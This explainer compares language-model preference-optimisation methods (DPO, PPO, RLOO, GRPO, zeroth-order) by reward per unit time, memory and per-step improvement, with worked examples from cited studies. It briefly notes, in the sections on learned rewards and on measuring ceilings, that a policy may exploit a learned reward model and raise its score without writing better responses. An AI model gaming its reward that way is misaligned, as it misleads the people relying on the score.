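# Comparing preference-optimisation methods by reward per unit of time, peak memory and improvement per step

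## The methods and what each does in one training step

Preference optimisation methods train a language model towards the responses that people prefer. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that train it on comparisons between answers. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is newer and simpler. Some methods generate new text at every step and keep four networks running, while others only read a stored file of comparisons. These differences largely determine how long a step takes and how much GPU memory it needs, and they also affect how much the step improves the model.

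### The objective that the methods share

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The training data are *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred.

In RLHF the pairs serve to train another network, the *reward model*, which gives a response a single score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They built their reward model by putting a new output layer on the fine-tuned language model, and they read the score at the token that marks the end of the response. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

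probability that A beats B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

A wins about 73% of the time with a one-point lead and about 88% with a two-point lead. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the fit. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and a gain of 0.5 may not mean the same under two different reward models.

A policy that pursues the score alone tends to degrade into incoherent text, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out. Developers therefore keep a frozen *reference model*, usually the fine-tuned model as it stood before preference training, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same responses. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning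 Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the policy should maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response the penalty is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. Suppose the reward model gives a response 3 points, β is 0.1, and the policy has become 148 times as likely as the reference to write it. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalised reward is 2.5. A reward curve may show either number, and two curves are comparable only if both show the same one.

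The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor directly, because it is a sum over every possible response. The methods below approximate this policy in different ways.

### One step of each method

**Offline DPO** rearranges the exact solution so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs no reward model:

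loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

A step takes a batch of stored pairs, runs both responses in each pair through the policy and the reference, computes the loss, and backpropagates it through the policy to work out how each weight affects the loss. At the first update the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. In *Lecture 6*, a course lecture on DPO, Lambert derives the gradient and shows that pairs contribute more to it when the policy ranks them wrongly. Because the reference never changes, Lambert also advises computing its log-probabilities once in advance, so that the reference doesn't take up memory during training.

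**Online DPO** keeps DPO's loss but replaces the stored pairs with new ones generated during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each step samples two responses from the current policy, has another language model judge which is better, and applies the DPO loss to that pair. The judge scores the pair in both orders, because language models can favour a response for its position. No gradient flows through the sampling or the judging, so only the policy's weights change. Guo and colleagues used a judge from the largest class of Google's PaLM 2 models and a policy from the smallest, so judging adds noticeably to the compute for each step. A reward model can replace the judge.

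**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is the classic RLHF algorithm and the heaviest of the group. It adds a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward of a partly written response. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each complete response, the reference supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic makes a prediction at every token. PPO then computes an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, clipping the objective so that moving a token's probability too far from its old value brings no further gain.

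The critic is trained alongside the policy, while the reward model stays frozen. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that freezing the reward model keeps the target fixed, whereas the critic has to keep learning because the return it predicts changes whenever the policy changes.

**RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drops the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's treatment of each token as a separate action is unnecessary when the reward model scores only finished responses, so they treat the whole response as one action. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. In their experiments, RLOO outperformed PPO on every dataset and model. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, which suggests that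 the policy rarely moved far enough to need it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which also compares responses to the same prompt. It keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the critic, a network that is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes two more differences from PPO: the standard implementation puts the KL penalty in the loss, and practitioners often sample far more responses per prompt because each response is judged only against the others.

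The two advantage formulas, for response *i* in a group of *k*, are:

RLOO: advantage of *i* = reward of *i* − mean reward of the other *k* − 1 responses

GRPO: advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of all *k*) ÷ standard deviation of all *k* rewards

Take four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
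|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

Within one prompt, the RLOO and GRPO advantages differ only by a constant factor, but that factor changes from prompt to prompt. If another prompt's rewards are 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, RLOO's largest advantage shrinks to 0.13, while GRPO's is 1.41, nearly as large as before, because GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation. GRPO therefore gives this prompt almost as much weight as the first, even though its responses have nearly identical rewards. When all four rewards are equal, both formulas give zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing about reward from the time spent generating and scoring the group.

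**Zeroth-order methods** estimate the update direction without backpropagation. DPO, PPO, RLOO and GRPO are normally first-order, meaning they use backpropagation to compute exact gradients of their loss. A zeroth-order method shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the objective, does the same in the opposite direction, and then updates the weights along that direction according to the difference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) applied this estimator, called SPSA, to language models. One estimate takes two forward passes, and averaging *n* estimates takes 2*n*. Single-measurement estimators also exist, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that two measurements often give better finite-time convergence guarantees.

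Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay*, apply the idea to preference optimisation with a method named ZOPrO. ZOPrO evaluates RLOO's objective at the two nudged settings. It also biases the random direction towards the way the policy moved in the previous iteration, with a bias that fades as the current iteration proceeds. ZOPrO needs no backward pass, but it still has to generate responses because RLOO's objective depends on them. Each estimate takes two rounds of generation if the implementation samples afresh for each nudged policy, or one if it reuses a single set of responses.

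The table sets the methods side by side. Where an automatic answer checker supplies the reward, the reward model drops out of it.

| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Networks trained | Networks held | Passes on one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None (reads two stored ones) | Policy | Policy; reference, unless cached | Forward: policy, reference. Backward: policy |
| Online DPO | 2 | Policy | Policy, reference, judge or reward model | Generation. Forward: judge, reference, policy. Backward: policy |
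| PPO | 1 or more | Policy, critic | Policy, critic, reference, reward model | Generation. Forward: all four. Backward: policy, critic |
| RLOO | 2 or more | Policy | Policy, reference, reward model | Generation. Forward: all three. Backward: policy |
| GRPO | 2 or more, often many | Policy | Policy, reference, reward model | Generation. Forward: all three. Backward: policy |
| Zeroth-order (ZOPrO) | 2 or more, as in RLOO | Policy | Policy, reference, reward model | Generation. Forward: reward model, reference, policy at two nudged settings. Backward: none |

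Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If all networks are the same size and the trainer goes through each batch once, PPO does roughly ten forward passes' worth of arithmetic per response: one to generate it, three to read it with the reference, reward model and critic, and six to train the policy and critic. RLOO and GRPO do about six. Offline DPO does about four per response, or eight per pair. GRPO does less work per response than PPO because it has no critic, but sampling more responses per prompt can easily outweigh that saving. With eight responses, GRPO does about 48 forward passes' worth of arithmetic per prompt, compared with ten for PPO with one response.

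### Why generation is slow

The amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to time here, because the policy cannot generate the tokens of a response in parallel. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a 500-token response takes about 500 sequential passes through the policy. Caching intermediate results avoids reprocessing the earlier text, but the passes must still run one after another. Once the response is finished, a single forward pass gives the probabilities at all 500 positions, because every token is already known.

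Offline DPO trains only on existing responses, so its training step is much like that of supervised fine-tuning. It computes a loss on the text and then runs a backward pass. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also processes a rejected response alongside each chosen one, and it runs a forward pass through the reference model unless those results are already cached.

The drawback of this saving is that the policy gets no feedback on its own responses. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible responses, in which the data compare only two and the reference model gives the third zero probability. A policy that gives the third response some probability can still minimise DPO's loss, but it cannot optimise the RLHF objective because the KL penalty rules it out.

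The share of an online method's time spent on generation depends on the system. *RLEP* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, describes rollouts (responses sampled from the policy during training) as the dominant part of wall-clock time. Besta and colleagues caution that this may not be true of every system. A well-built system can start scoring short responses while it is still generating long ones, which reduces the time spent waiting.

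### Updates, iterations, epochs and samples

Papers use "step" for several things. An *update* is one change the optimiser makes to the policy's weights. An *iteration* is one cycle of generating, scoring and learning. An *epoch* is one pass over a set of data, and a *sample* is a single response, which some papers call a trajectory, an episode or a completion.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of models that call tools, shows how much these counts can differ. Its reward came from an exact-match check on answers, with no learned preferences. One "PPO step" in the study is a whole iteration. It generates five responses to each of 256 prompts, giving 1,280 samples, then runs four epochs over them in mini-batches of 64, giving 80 updates. The full run of 500 steps therefore contains 40,000 updates and 640,000 samples. "Epoch" also has two senses in the study: each step makes four passes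 over its batch of responses, while the full run makes only three quarters of a pass over the pool of prompts. In Guo and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, a training step is one update.

The number of updates per iteration can change even when the number of samples stays the same. The *RLEP* experiments drew 512 samples per iteration, which gave 16 updates with mini-batches of 32 and eight with mini-batches of 64. Accuracy rose faster at first with the smaller mini-batches but ended higher with the larger ones. Some code does not fix the number of updates in advance. The PPO listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows up to ten epochs per batch but stops early once the policy has moved too far, so one iteration may have ten times as many updates as the next.

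Galatolo and colleagues use "iteration" for a still larger unit, with many steps and possibly several epochs of policy training, after which they collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Their "per iteration" figures therefore cover quite a different amount of training from those in *Knowing When to Ask*.

### Learned rewards and automatic checking

Much of the recent work on training speed uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which needs no preference data. A program checks each response, for instance by matching a mathematical answer or running unit tests on code. One scheme that Zeng and colleagues describe gives 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. It then adds 2 points for a fully correct answer, or subtracts 1.5 for a mismatch and 2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. Total scores range from −3 to 3, and anyone who applies the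 same rules to a response will get the same score.

A learned reward estimates what annotators would prefer, and a policy can raise the estimate without writing anything that people like better. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues evaluated their models with a different language model from the one that supplied the training labels. A learned reward also needs a forward pass through a large network for every response, whereas matching an answer takes almost no computation, though running a test suite may take a while. Coarse scores from a checker produce ties more often, and RLOO and GRPO get no learning signal from a prompt whose responses all tie.

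Evidence from answer-checked training is still useful for preference optimisation when it concerns steps the two share, such as the time to generate a response or the memory for a backward pass. Their reward curves are much less likely to have the same shape.

### The quantities to compare

Start with *improvement per step*: the reward gain (mean reward now minus mean reward at the start, on the same prompts) divided by the number of updates. *Reward rate* divides the same gain by the time taken to reach it. The two are linked:

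reward rate = improvement per step ÷ time per step

Suppose one method gains 0.010 in reward per step and each step takes 30 seconds, while another gains 0.004 per step and takes eight seconds. The first improves more per step, but the second gains more per minute (0.030 against 0.020). Galatolo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in zeroth-order training, where each step brings very little improvement but takes much less time and memory.

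Guo and colleagues plotted win rate (how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's) against training steps, and online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps. This plot doesn't show the extra time each online step took to generate two responses and have them judged. On a time axis, online DPO would overtake at a later point in the offline run.

*Peak memory*, the most GPU memory in use at any moment of training, is not in the formula and acts more like a threshold. A method is no use on hardware that can't hold its networks, however high its reward rate.

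## Why final reward alone can mislead

Reward rate can count samples instead of updates, which helps when two methods' updates differ in size. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, write it as a product:

reward gained per unit of time = reward gained per sample × samples processed per unit of time

They call the first factor learning effectiveness and the second throughput. The equation helps to explain how a table of final rewards can mislead, but it is true by definition, so it can't show which method is better.

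Suppose method A gains 0.02 in reward per thousand samples and method B gains 0.01. A processes 1,000 samples an hour and B processes 3,000. If both train on 12,000 samples, A finishes 0.24 above its starting reward and B finishes 0.12 above, so A ranks higher in a table of final rewards. But A took 12 hours and B took 4, and if B keeps learning at the same pace for 12 hours, it gains 0.36.

Raising one of the two factors can also lower the other. In a loop that alternates between generating and training, reward per sample is highest when the policy makes one update per batch, because every response then comes from the current policy. But small batches leave GPUs underused. Generating enough responses for many updates at once keeps the GPUs busier, but the later updates then learn from responses from an older policy. Beyond some point, the stale data slow learning more than the extra throughput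 speeds it up. Piché and colleagues' system, which they tested on mathematics problems with an answer checker, learned about twice as fast as a conventional loop, mainly because of higher throughput.

### What a final score leaves out

A final score shows how far a run had progressed when it was stopped, but not how long it took. Comparing runs at equal step counts doesn't fix this. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), which compares ways of allocating rollouts between prompts, reports benchmark accuracy after a fixed number of steps but cautions that this does not equalise compute. One of the methods it tests is DAPO, a relative of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards all tie and samples new ones until the batch is full. In that comparison, a DAPO step generates three times as many rollouts as a GRPO step.

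The stopping point matters as well, because curves bend at different times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy in training on mathematics problems, again with an answer checker:

reward gain = (ceiling − starting reward) × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^b)

Here C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and b sets how steeply the curve climbs. Take a fast method that can gain 0.20 in total and is halfway there at 1,000 GPU-hours, and a slow method that can gain 0.30 and is halfway there at 3,000. With b = 2 for both, the gains are:

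| Run stops at | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 GPU-hours | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6,000 GPU-hours | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The curves cross at about 3,900 GPU-hours. A researcher who stops at 3,000 will prefer the fast method, even though the slow one has half of its improvement still to come.

Khatri and colleagues found, for example, that letting the policy write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the eventual accuracy. Small batches could look better early on, but larger ones overtook them as compute grew.

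### When final reward is the right measure

If the budget is ample and only the quality of the finished model matters, the best choice is the method with the highest ceiling. Khatri and colleagues built their training recipe this way, taking the option with the higher ceiling if there was one and otherwise the more efficient option. For instance, raising the numerical precision of the policy's last layer lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Under the fitted curve, no amount of extra training at the lower precision would have closed that gap. By contrast, Piché and colleagues' training loop and a more common asynchronous loop had similar ceilings but approached them at different speeds, so someone with plenty of time could reasonably have used either.

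The comparison then has to measure the ceiling, either by running close to it or by extrapolating. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their runs and closely predicted the next 8,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 on the ceiling, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one is better. Their fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve is unstable, and many experiments are far shorter than that. When the reward comes from a learned model, the policy may also learn to exploit that model during a long run.

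### Dense rewards at equal updates, tokens and time

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, directly tested how much a ranking depends on the budget. They trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers, and none of the results below involves preference data or a reward model. The 1,668 runs took 1,468 GPU-hours in total, about as much compute as Khatri and colleagues exclude from the start of a single fit.

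Standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, GRPO penalises the good lines too. *Dense rewards* are meant to avoid this by giving different parts of a response different credit. The study's main dense reward is a Monte-Carlo reward, which cuts each response at five fixed points and samples four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment gets credit according to how much that chance rises or falls across it. The trainer then discards the continuations.

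Each method had the same budget of generated tokens, including continuations and any groups it sampled and discarded. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the budget was 12.25 million tokens, enough for about 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward. The team also timed every stage of training, excluding evaluation and logging. Each run used one GPU, so hours equal GPU-hours. To compare two methods at equal time, they took both methods' accuracy when the faster one used up its tokens.

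Accuracy is the share of correct responses on 200 held-out problems, with eight responses sampled per problem. The team used the first evaluation after the budget ran out, not the best checkpoint. Within a study, runs with the same random seed shared prompts and evaluation samples, so each seed gave a paired difference.

Singh and colleagues also preregistered each study by writing down the hypotheses, the main comparisons and the margin within which they would call two methods equivalent before running it. They kept the plans in the project's own repository rather than a public registry, so the evidence for the plans' dates comes from file records. The plans included the equal-token comparisons reported below. The equal-update and equal-time comparisons are exploratory unless the text says otherwise.

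On Qwen2.5-1.5B the Monte-Carlo reward beat standard GRPO by 1.5 percentage points at equal updates. It lost by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 at equal training time. The first two figures come from five seeds and the third from twelve new ones, on which the equal-token gap was 14.9. The team used the same twelve seeds to try cheaper versions with one or two continuations per cut:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the token budget | Gap to GRPO at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal time |
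|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The token shares are close to a simple estimate. Each response gets four continuations at each of five cuts, or 20 in total. Because they start partway through, each covers about half a response on average, so together they use about as many tokens as ten full responses. That makes the continuations' share about ten elevenths, or 91%. With the same number of tokens, standard GRPO made 584 updates in the original five-seed study. The comparison at equal updates therefore stops GRPO after less than a tenth of the updates it could have made with those tokens.

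A test on gradients alone would also have favoured the Monte-Carlo reward. Singh and colleagues estimated how much a single well-sized update should improve accuracy at the start of training, allowing for noise. By this estimate, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The per-token estimates ranked the three versions in the same order as training did. But when the team used the test to predict accuracy, it overestimated the results of all five dense rewards they checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, an error at least as large as many of the gains researchers hope to detect.

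### Why tokens and GPU-hours disagree

The gap at equal time is about half the gap at equal tokens because the policy never trains on the continuations. An inference engine can generate them in large batches, which takes much less time per token than generating a response and then training on it. Standard GRPO took 1,552 seconds to use 12.25 million tokens, while the Monte-Carlo reward took 491 seconds to use the same number. Updates took 940 seconds with GRPO. With the Monte-Carlo reward, updates took 80 seconds and computing credit, mostly by generating continuations, took 357. Per update, the Monte-Carlo reward used about 12 times as many tokens as GRPO but only about four times as much total time.

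A token count can also make a method look too good. One alternative in the study replaces continuations with a small critic, a regression on the policy's internal activations, and generates no extra tokens. In one form it finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens, over 24 seeds. But running and refitting the critic added 23% to the training time, and at equal time the method was 0.7 points behind. Even the lead at equal tokens depended on where the run stopped, since two evaluations earlier it was 0.3 points behind.

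The 7.8-point figure comes from Monte-Carlo runs that ended after about eight minutes, when GRPO still had most of its training ahead of it, so a dense reward might catch up with more time. Singh and colleagues preregistered a study to test this. They raised the response limit from 380 to 768 tokens and gave four dense-reward variants at least as much time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget, about 1.3 hours on an older GPU. With four continuations per cut, the Monte-Carlo reward trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one, it trailed by 1.1, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 behind to 0.5 ahead, so that comparison is unresolved. A variant that also trained on its continuations did worst, at 5.2 points behind, because the extra training took up most of its time.

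The longer limit probably accounts for some of the improvement. At 380 tokens, 73% of the untrained model's responses were cut off, so every method had to learn, in part, to finish within the limit. GRPO's many more updates would help it learn this. The large deficits in the table may therefore be partly due to the short limit, although no variant beat GRPO under the longer one either.

In an earlier study of a similar idea, by contrast, the gain per update was large enough to outweigh the slower iterations. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's critic with Monte-Carlo estimates from nine extra rollouts at each reasoning step, also on mathematics with an answer checker. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long on a 7-billion one, but it reached PPO's best accuracy sooner on both. On the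 smaller model it took a third of the time and a ninth of the updates. On the larger, PPO took 1.51 times as long as VinePPO and needed 2.8 times as many updates.

The two results don't contradict each other. Kazemnejad and colleagues timed their method against PPO, which runs and trains a full-sized critic, whereas Singh and colleagues' baseline has no critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues also estimated values at every reasoning step, used a KL penalty, and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues tested a VinePPO-style variant, which they describe as an adaptation and not a reproduction, and it finished 1.1 points behind GRPO in the longer study. At its own, shorter training time, the variant had been level with GRPO. It rose fastest at first and then flattened out.

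It is uncertain how either result would carry over to learned preferences, but the extra samples would take more compute because a reward model would have to score every continuation.

### Prompt selection and a better-tuned baseline

Some gains remain when compute is matched. Singh and colleagues also tested a way of choosing prompts that produces fewer tied groups, which are useless to GRPO. Before each update, a critic predicts how often the policy would solve each of 24 candidate prompts. The trainer keeps the six with predictions nearest to one half and adds two at random. This requires a forward pass over the candidates but no token generation.

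At equal tokens, the filter improved accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Runs took 9 to 14% longer, and at equal time the gains shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points. These gains are small, but they were measured over 54 and 60 seeds, and the equal-token gains also appeared on 1,543 test problems that none of the earlier studies had used. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. The filter tended to help where the policy was likely to fail on most of the candidates. Predictions based on this rule were correct in five of six preregistered tests, but four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common outcome.

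Two controls addressed other explanations. The filter screens 24 prompts for every eight it uses, so it moves through the training set three times as fast as GRPO, which alone might help. The team tested this by training on eight prompts picked at random from the same 24, which did no better than standard GRPO. The second control replaced the default answer checker, which accepted the last number in a response if the policy had not put its answer in the required box. Some runs had gradually stopped using the box, and a strict checker removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

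The filter's advantage came mostly early in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points less than a fifth of the way through the token budget, then fell to 0.8 by the end. In a separate study of Qwen3-0.6B with the strict checker, a lead of 1.9 points at the usual budget fell to 0.5 when both methods trained for twice as long, and the 95% interval then included zero. The filter was still useful because it reached GRPO's final accuracy on these two models with 22% fewer tokens and 13 to 15% less training time. Someone who compared only the final scores of very long runs might have missed this saving.

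Tuning GRPO's learning rate achieved almost as much as adding the filter. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points and brought it level with the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change put GRPO more than three points ahead of the filter at the normal rate for the first quarter of the budget, but GRPO fell behind before the halfway mark and finished 4.0 points below. Starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero avoided most of the late loss, and GRPO then finished within half a point of the filter. Under that schedule, the filter added only 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the team had kept to the original learning rate, they would have credited the filter with an improvement that was largely available from tuning GRPO.

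## Measuring improvement per step

Dividing a reward gain by the number of updates, samples or iterations that produced it can give three very different pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using an answer checker. They varied the number of prompts per update and sampled eight responses to each prompt. Two of their runs started from the same model, used the same hardware and reached almost the same accuracy:

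| Prompts per update | Updates | Responses trained on | Hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 | 77.5% |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 | 77.2% |

With 1,024 prompts, the policy improved about eight times as much per update but no more per sample. It improved about 1.4 times as much per hour because the larger batches raised throughput. Each iteration contained one update, so the figures per update and per iteration are the same. In a loop that makes 80 updates per iteration, the gain per iteration would be 80 times the average gain per update.

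Larger batches worked this well only because Li and colleagues also raised the learning rate, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts but kept the learning rate the same, the policy needed 204,800 responses and 16.9 hours to reach the 77% target. With the higher rate, it needed 122,880 responses and 9.5 hours. The rule stopped working at 2,048 prompts, where the policy needed 60% more responses than at 128. These counts are rough because the evaluations were far apart. For example, the run with 256 prompts and the higher rate counts as reaching the target at a checkpoint where it scored 76.7%.

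A claim that one method improves more per update therefore means little without the number of responses in each update.

### Estimating the rate from noisy rewards

The difference in mean reward between one training batch and the next is a poor estimate of improvement. Suppose the policy gains 0.001 per update, and its average reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean over 64 random prompts then has a standard error of about 0.04 from the choice of prompts alone. The difference between two such batches has a standard error of about 0.05, which is fifty times the improvement.

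Training batches can also be unrepresentative. Li and colleagues' sampler favours prompts that the policy solves about half the time. With such a sampler, the mean training reward may barely move while the policy gets much better.

It is better to evaluate the policy at regular intervals on one fixed set of held-out prompts, fit a straight line to the results and take its slope. Because the prompts never change, their difficulty cancels out. Suppose there are 500 prompts with four responses each, and rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4. The sampling error of one evaluation is 0.4 ÷ √2,000, or about 0.009. With eleven evaluations spaced 20 updates apart, the standard error of the slope is

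0.009 ÷ (20 × √110) ≈ 0.00004 per update

where 110 is the sum of the squared distances from the middle evaluation, counted in intervals. A true slope of 0.001 would stand out clearly. This error covers only the sampling of responses, though, and another training seed could give a different slope.

The slope also depends on the window. Progress usually slows as reward approaches its ceiling, so a method that is already ahead can have a lower slope only because it has less left to gain. Slopes are easiest to compare when both methods start from the same policy or when both windows cover the same range of reward.

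### Learning rate and gradient noise

The gradient is the direction in weight space that increases the objective fastest. An update moves the weights along an estimate of the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far they move. Lengthening the step improves the objective more at first, but the true gradient changes as the weights move, and too long a step makes the policy worse. Noise in the estimate makes the best step shorter because part of the movement is in random directions.

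McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the best improvement that one update can be expected to make:

best improvement = noise-free improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

Here B is the number of samples in the batch. The noise scale is roughly the variance of the gradient from a single sample divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For a noise scale of 1,000 samples, the formula gives:

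| Batch size | Improvement per update, as a share of the noise-free maximum | Improvement per sample, as a share of the small-batch maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |

The best learning rate follows the same formula, and a step more than twice as long as the best one can reduce performance. McCandlish and colleagues found that with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each weight, the best rate rose more slowly than the batch size and then levelled off.

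The derivation assumes a well-chosen learning rate and considers only the next update, but what is best for one update may not be best for the whole run. In experiments on image classifiers, games and a small language model, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The largest useful batch typically grew at least tenfold during a run, so a batch size that suits both methods early on may be too small for one of them later.

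Gradient noise can also depend on how the batch is divided between prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that gradients are noisier with eight responses per prompt than with one response per prompt and eight times as many prompts. Li and colleagues found little difference between eight and sixteen responses per prompt when the total number of responses was the same, so most of the harm may come from the first few extra responses per prompt.

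### Noise and bias in PPO and GRPO

A larger batch averages out noise in the gradient, but it can't correct bias, where the gradient points the wrong way on average. PPO's critic can cause bias through bootstrapping, which means judging a token by the critic's prediction a little further into the response instead of waiting for the final reward. Bootstrapping reduces noise because the prediction varies less than the actual outcome, but it also adds the critic's errors to the gradient. GRPO uses actual rewards, so its gradient is noisier but has no error from a critic.

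Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, study this trade-off through the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its expected value is approximately

expected cosine ≈ c ÷ √(1 + v/B)

where c is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true one, v is the estimator's noise scale, and B is the number of responses in the batch.

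The formula divides the average length of the batch gradient's component along the true gradient by the typical length of the whole batch gradient. If m is the length of the estimator's average gradient, the first length is c × m, because noise averages to zero. The second is m × √(1 + v/B), because noise makes the whole batch gradient longer.

For a short step of fixed length, the expected gain is roughly the product of the step length, the length of the true gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. Doubling the cosine therefore doubles the improvement per update if both estimators start from the same policy.

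In a made-up example, one estimator uses a critic and has c = 0.8 and v = 400, and another has no critic and has c = 1 and v = 1,600.

| Batch size | Expected cosine with critic | Expected cosine without critic |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The critic's lower noise matters more than its bias until the curves cross at a batch size of about 1,730. Beyond that, the bias matters more because it limits the critic's cosine to 0.8 at any batch size.

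Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They measured c and v at a batch size of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003 on one task and 0.015 on the other. The cosine is less closely related to progress for language models, where Adam rescales the gradient and some of the data are slightly out of date.

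### When a critic repays its compute

The full study included more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Besides the control tasks, it covered mathematics, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and terminal tasks, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model runs commands on a computer. The rewards came from answer checkers or hidden tests, so the results don't involve learned preferences.

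PPO and GRPO trained on equal numbers of responses per update and made equal numbers of updates. Wei and colleagues also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic. For the first token of a long response, the actual final reward made up almost none, 14% or 51% of the advantage estimate, and bootstrapping supplied the rest. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up with each version:

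| Weight of the actual reward in PPO | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Not tested |
| 14% | Level from 1,024 | Level at 2,048 |
| 51% | Level from 256 | Level at 2,048 |

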